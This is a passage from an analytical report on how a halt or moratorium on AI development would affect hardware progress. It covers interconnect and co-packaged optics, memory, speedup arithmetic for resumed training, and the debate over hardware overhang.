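**Lower cost per bit** has support from the widest range of buyers. Future Markets, Inc.'s *The Global Co-Packaged Optics Market 2026-2036* forecasts that pluggable transceivers will remain dominant among telecoms operators, ordinary businesses and cloud services that need less bandwidth. Most of these buyers would remain under any of the three halts, so conventional optics would keep getting cheaper. Prices might fall fastest in the first year as suppliers cleared unsold lasers, but those price cuts would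 not reflect technical gains and could lead factories to close.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) would do worse. Under a ceiling or a halt on development, its cost might stop falling if NVIDIA dropped its optical domains. A moratorium would remove nearly all of CPO's remaining American customers.

### Who else pays for the other gains

The timings in the table are rough judgements and assume a halt under which serving remains legal. They refer to when technical progress or investment would slow, which can be long after orders fall.

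| Source of gains | Who else buys it | How soon a loss of demand would show |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up domains and CPO | Companies that serve models; almost no one outside AI | 1–3 years |
| Transistor scaling | Makers of phones, PCs and servers | 3–5 years or more |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Companies that serve models; a few supercomputing centres | 2–3 years |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Companies that serve models; makers of phones and PCs that run small ones | 2–4 years, with the next new chip design |
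| Advanced packaging | Makers of server processors and network chips | 1–3 years |
| Software | Companies that serve models; universities and volunteers | Within months if the law restricts research, otherwise slowly |

Shortages would delay the effect in several rows. The investment firm Apollo reported in *The Growing Compute Shortage* (June 2026) that memory prices were surging and that TSMC's capacity was effectively sold out. A supplier with a long queue can lose some customers and still run its factories at full capacity.

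After interconnect, the gains most likely to stall first are those in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips beside an accelerator's processor. Like scale-up links, this memory has few buyers outside AI. But memory limits the speed of token generation for nearly every large model, while a domain of more than 72 GPUs helps only some of them. A company serving existing models would therefore give up larger domains before better memory.

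Training can also get faster without faster links. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), NVIDIA reports that a GB300 GPU trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,233 trillion operations a second, compared with 1,048 trillion for a GB200. The GB300 was 18% faster, with the same number of GPUs per rack and the same NVLink bandwidth. For a smaller model, Qwen3-235B, the gain was 6%.

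Gains from low-precision arithmetic could stall before interconnect gains for a reason unrelated to demand. Chips compute faster when each number has fewer bits, and designers have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, and either may make models too inaccurate.

Advanced packaging also depends heavily on AI orders, but under a ceiling on training, server processors and accelerators for serving models would still need it. So the claim that interconnect would stall first is plausible only in a narrow form. The loss of demand would probably stop NVIDIA's scale-up domains from growing beyond one or two hundred GPUs before it stopped any other hardware gain. Growth in bandwidth per chip would slow at about the same time as gains in memory and packaging, and ordinary optical links would keep getting cheaper for longer.

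### When training resumes

Suppose exposed communication took 30% of each training step before the halt, and chips become twice as fast during the halt while links stay the same. As in the earlier calculation, the cluster becomes only 1.54 times as fast, because communication takes as long as before.

More generally, if exposed communication takes a share c of the step and chips become a times as fast,

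speedup = 1 / ((1 − c)/a + c).

| Exposed communication before the halt | Chips 2 times as fast | Chips 4 times as fast | Chips 8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The last row shows a bad but real case. NVIDIA's engineers found that communication between experts can take up to 60% of training time for models like DeepSeek-V3 if the experts are spread over several servers and the software is unoptimised.

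A lab could make up the difference by buying more chips. To double its speed in the 30% case, it would need about 1.3 times as many of the new chips, assuming it could add them without slowing the others. That would be expensive but wouldn't prevent a large training run. The extra cost would be much higher after several generations of faster chips. With chips eight times as fast, the lab would need about three times as many to train eight times as fast.

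The formula holds domain size fixed. If domains would otherwise have grown, the lab might lose more, though Lightmatter's figure for that effect, a factor of about two, is uncertain.

### The debate on hardware overhang

Some opponents of a pause argue that computers would keep improving while it lasted, so labs could train far more capable models as soon as it ended. This unused computing power is called a hardware overhang. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, measures it by how quickly leading labs could increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to.

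An overhang leads to a sudden jump only if the restriction ends abruptly or someone evades it, and progress can then catch up with its old path. Stein-Perlman contrasts this with a simpler possibility, in which progress resumes at the old rate and a two-year pause delays it by two years. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two, because labs learn from each training run how to do a larger one. Networks also require this kind of step-by-step learning, as the slow start of large training runs on the GB200 NVL72 showed.

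*Against argument from overhang risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause would also reduce research on hardware, production and supporting infrastructure, because all depend on demand from AI labs. One commenter replied that NVIDIA also sells to gamers and that inference would keep growing. If each of three chip generations gave four times as much computing for the money, a lab could buy 64 times as much for the same money after three years. Another commenter thought existing commitments would delay any cut in hardware research for a few years.

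Both sides are partly right, because chips and links have different customers. The commenters have the better case on transistors. But if the whole factor of 64 came from faster chips, links did not improve, and exposed communication took 30% of training time to begin with, training would be only 3.2 times as fast. If the same factor came from cheaper chips, the loss would be much smaller, because each additional chip would come with its own links. Real progress would be a mixture, so an interconnect stall would reduce the overhang, but no one can calculate by how much without knowing how future chips will improve.

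History offers few examples of overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technical progress and found only one case in which an outside event caused a pause and faster growth followed. The land speed record hardly improved between 1939 and 1963, then rose quickly when drivers put jet engines in their cars. The aircraft industry had paid for those engines, so the pause in record attempts did not slow their development. Large scale-up domains are in nearly the opposite position because AI companies are almost their only customers.

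A second case from the same search, long-distance optical fibre, suggests how a stall in CPO might end. Progress in fibre paused because the fourth generation needed three changes to work at once. When all three were ready, performance quickly returned to its earlier trend. CPO also needs several parts to work together, including engines, lasers and fibre connectors. It could therefore catch up quickly if engineers kept working on those parts during a halt, but it is doubtful that they would.

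In the newest form of the debate, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They would pause software progress around 2030 but deliberately keep adding computing power, which could help with safety research. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033. Each tenfold increase would make a later burst of AI-driven AI research about five times as fast, so if the agreement broke down in 2033, the burst would be about 25 times as fast.

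A stall in link speeds could reduce that figure. If the 100-fold growth came from ten times as many chips, each ten times as fast, and communication previously took 30% of the running time, the useful growth would be 27-fold and the burst about 10 times as fast. But a stall would be less likely under this plan, because governments would want the hardware. It would also matter less for much of AI research, which consists of small experiments and model-generated code that fit within existing scale-up domains.

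Running many copies of a finished model depends even less on larger domains. The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects racing ahead to avoid an overhang, and it points out that the hardware used to train a model becomes available to run it once training ends. An interconnect stall could delay the training of a new model after a halt, but it would hardly limit how many copies could run afterwards.

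A shortage of computing power would also weaken the overhang. Albergotti reported in April 2026 that frontier labs feared they had bought too little computing power (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*). If paying users took up a lab's hardware during a halt, the lab would have to take capacity from customers or wait for new hardware to resume training.

### Software and a restart of optical production

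Better software could make up for stalled interconnect through one doubling of chip speed, but not through several. In the 30% example, suppose the old program overlapped none of its communication with computing. After chips double in speed, hiding half of the communication would cut the step to half its original time, which is the full twofold gain. With chips four times as fast, communication alone would still take 30% of the old step time, so even perfect overlap could make the cluster only 3.3 times as fast.

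Programs can also send less data. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a method for models whose experts are spread over 16 accelerators. The servers first share their tokens, then each server discards those it does not need and divides the rest among its accelerators. This replaces a single exchange among all 16 accelerators, and it raised training throughput by about 15%. A gain of that size would raise the speedup in the example from 1.54 to 1.77. Sending numbers with half as many bits would halve the traffic. But DeepSeek-V3's engineers already combined methods like these to cope with slow links, so labs have probably used up many of the easy gains.

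Engineers serving MoE models during a halt would keep improving the exchanges between experts, because serving needs them too. They would have less reason to improve gradient exchange, which only training uses, and a treaty that restricted AI research might forbid some of that work.

More efficient training methods would also help. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, three months of progress would offset the missing factor of 1.3. Carlsmith expects progress to slow in a pause that reduces research and computing for experiments. Such methods would also benefit a lab with better links, so they would make a stall less harmful without removing the disadvantage it causes.

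Production of ordinary optics could recover fairly quickly. According to I-Connect007, TrendForce expected shipments of optical transceivers to grow about 51% a year, from 26.5 million in 2023 to more than 92 million in 2026. Suppliers achieved much of that growth despite a laser shortage that Buckley reported would ease by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. The largest data centres take two to five years. A lab that had to build a new data centre after a halt could therefore order pluggable transceivers during construction, and links would not necessarily delay it. The gap would matter most to a lab that immediately resumed training on the racks it already had.

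CPO would take longer. The switches that analysts expected NVIDIA to ship in 2026 contain enough optical engines for only 70 to 100 NVL576 systems at full bandwidth, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 174. If production restarted at the 2026 level and grew by 51% a year, this one cluster would take all of the output for a year and a half to two years. That assumes the factories had stayed open and kept their engineers. If they had not, Cignal AI's figure of three to five years for the first large-scale deployment would be a better guide to how long the second would take.
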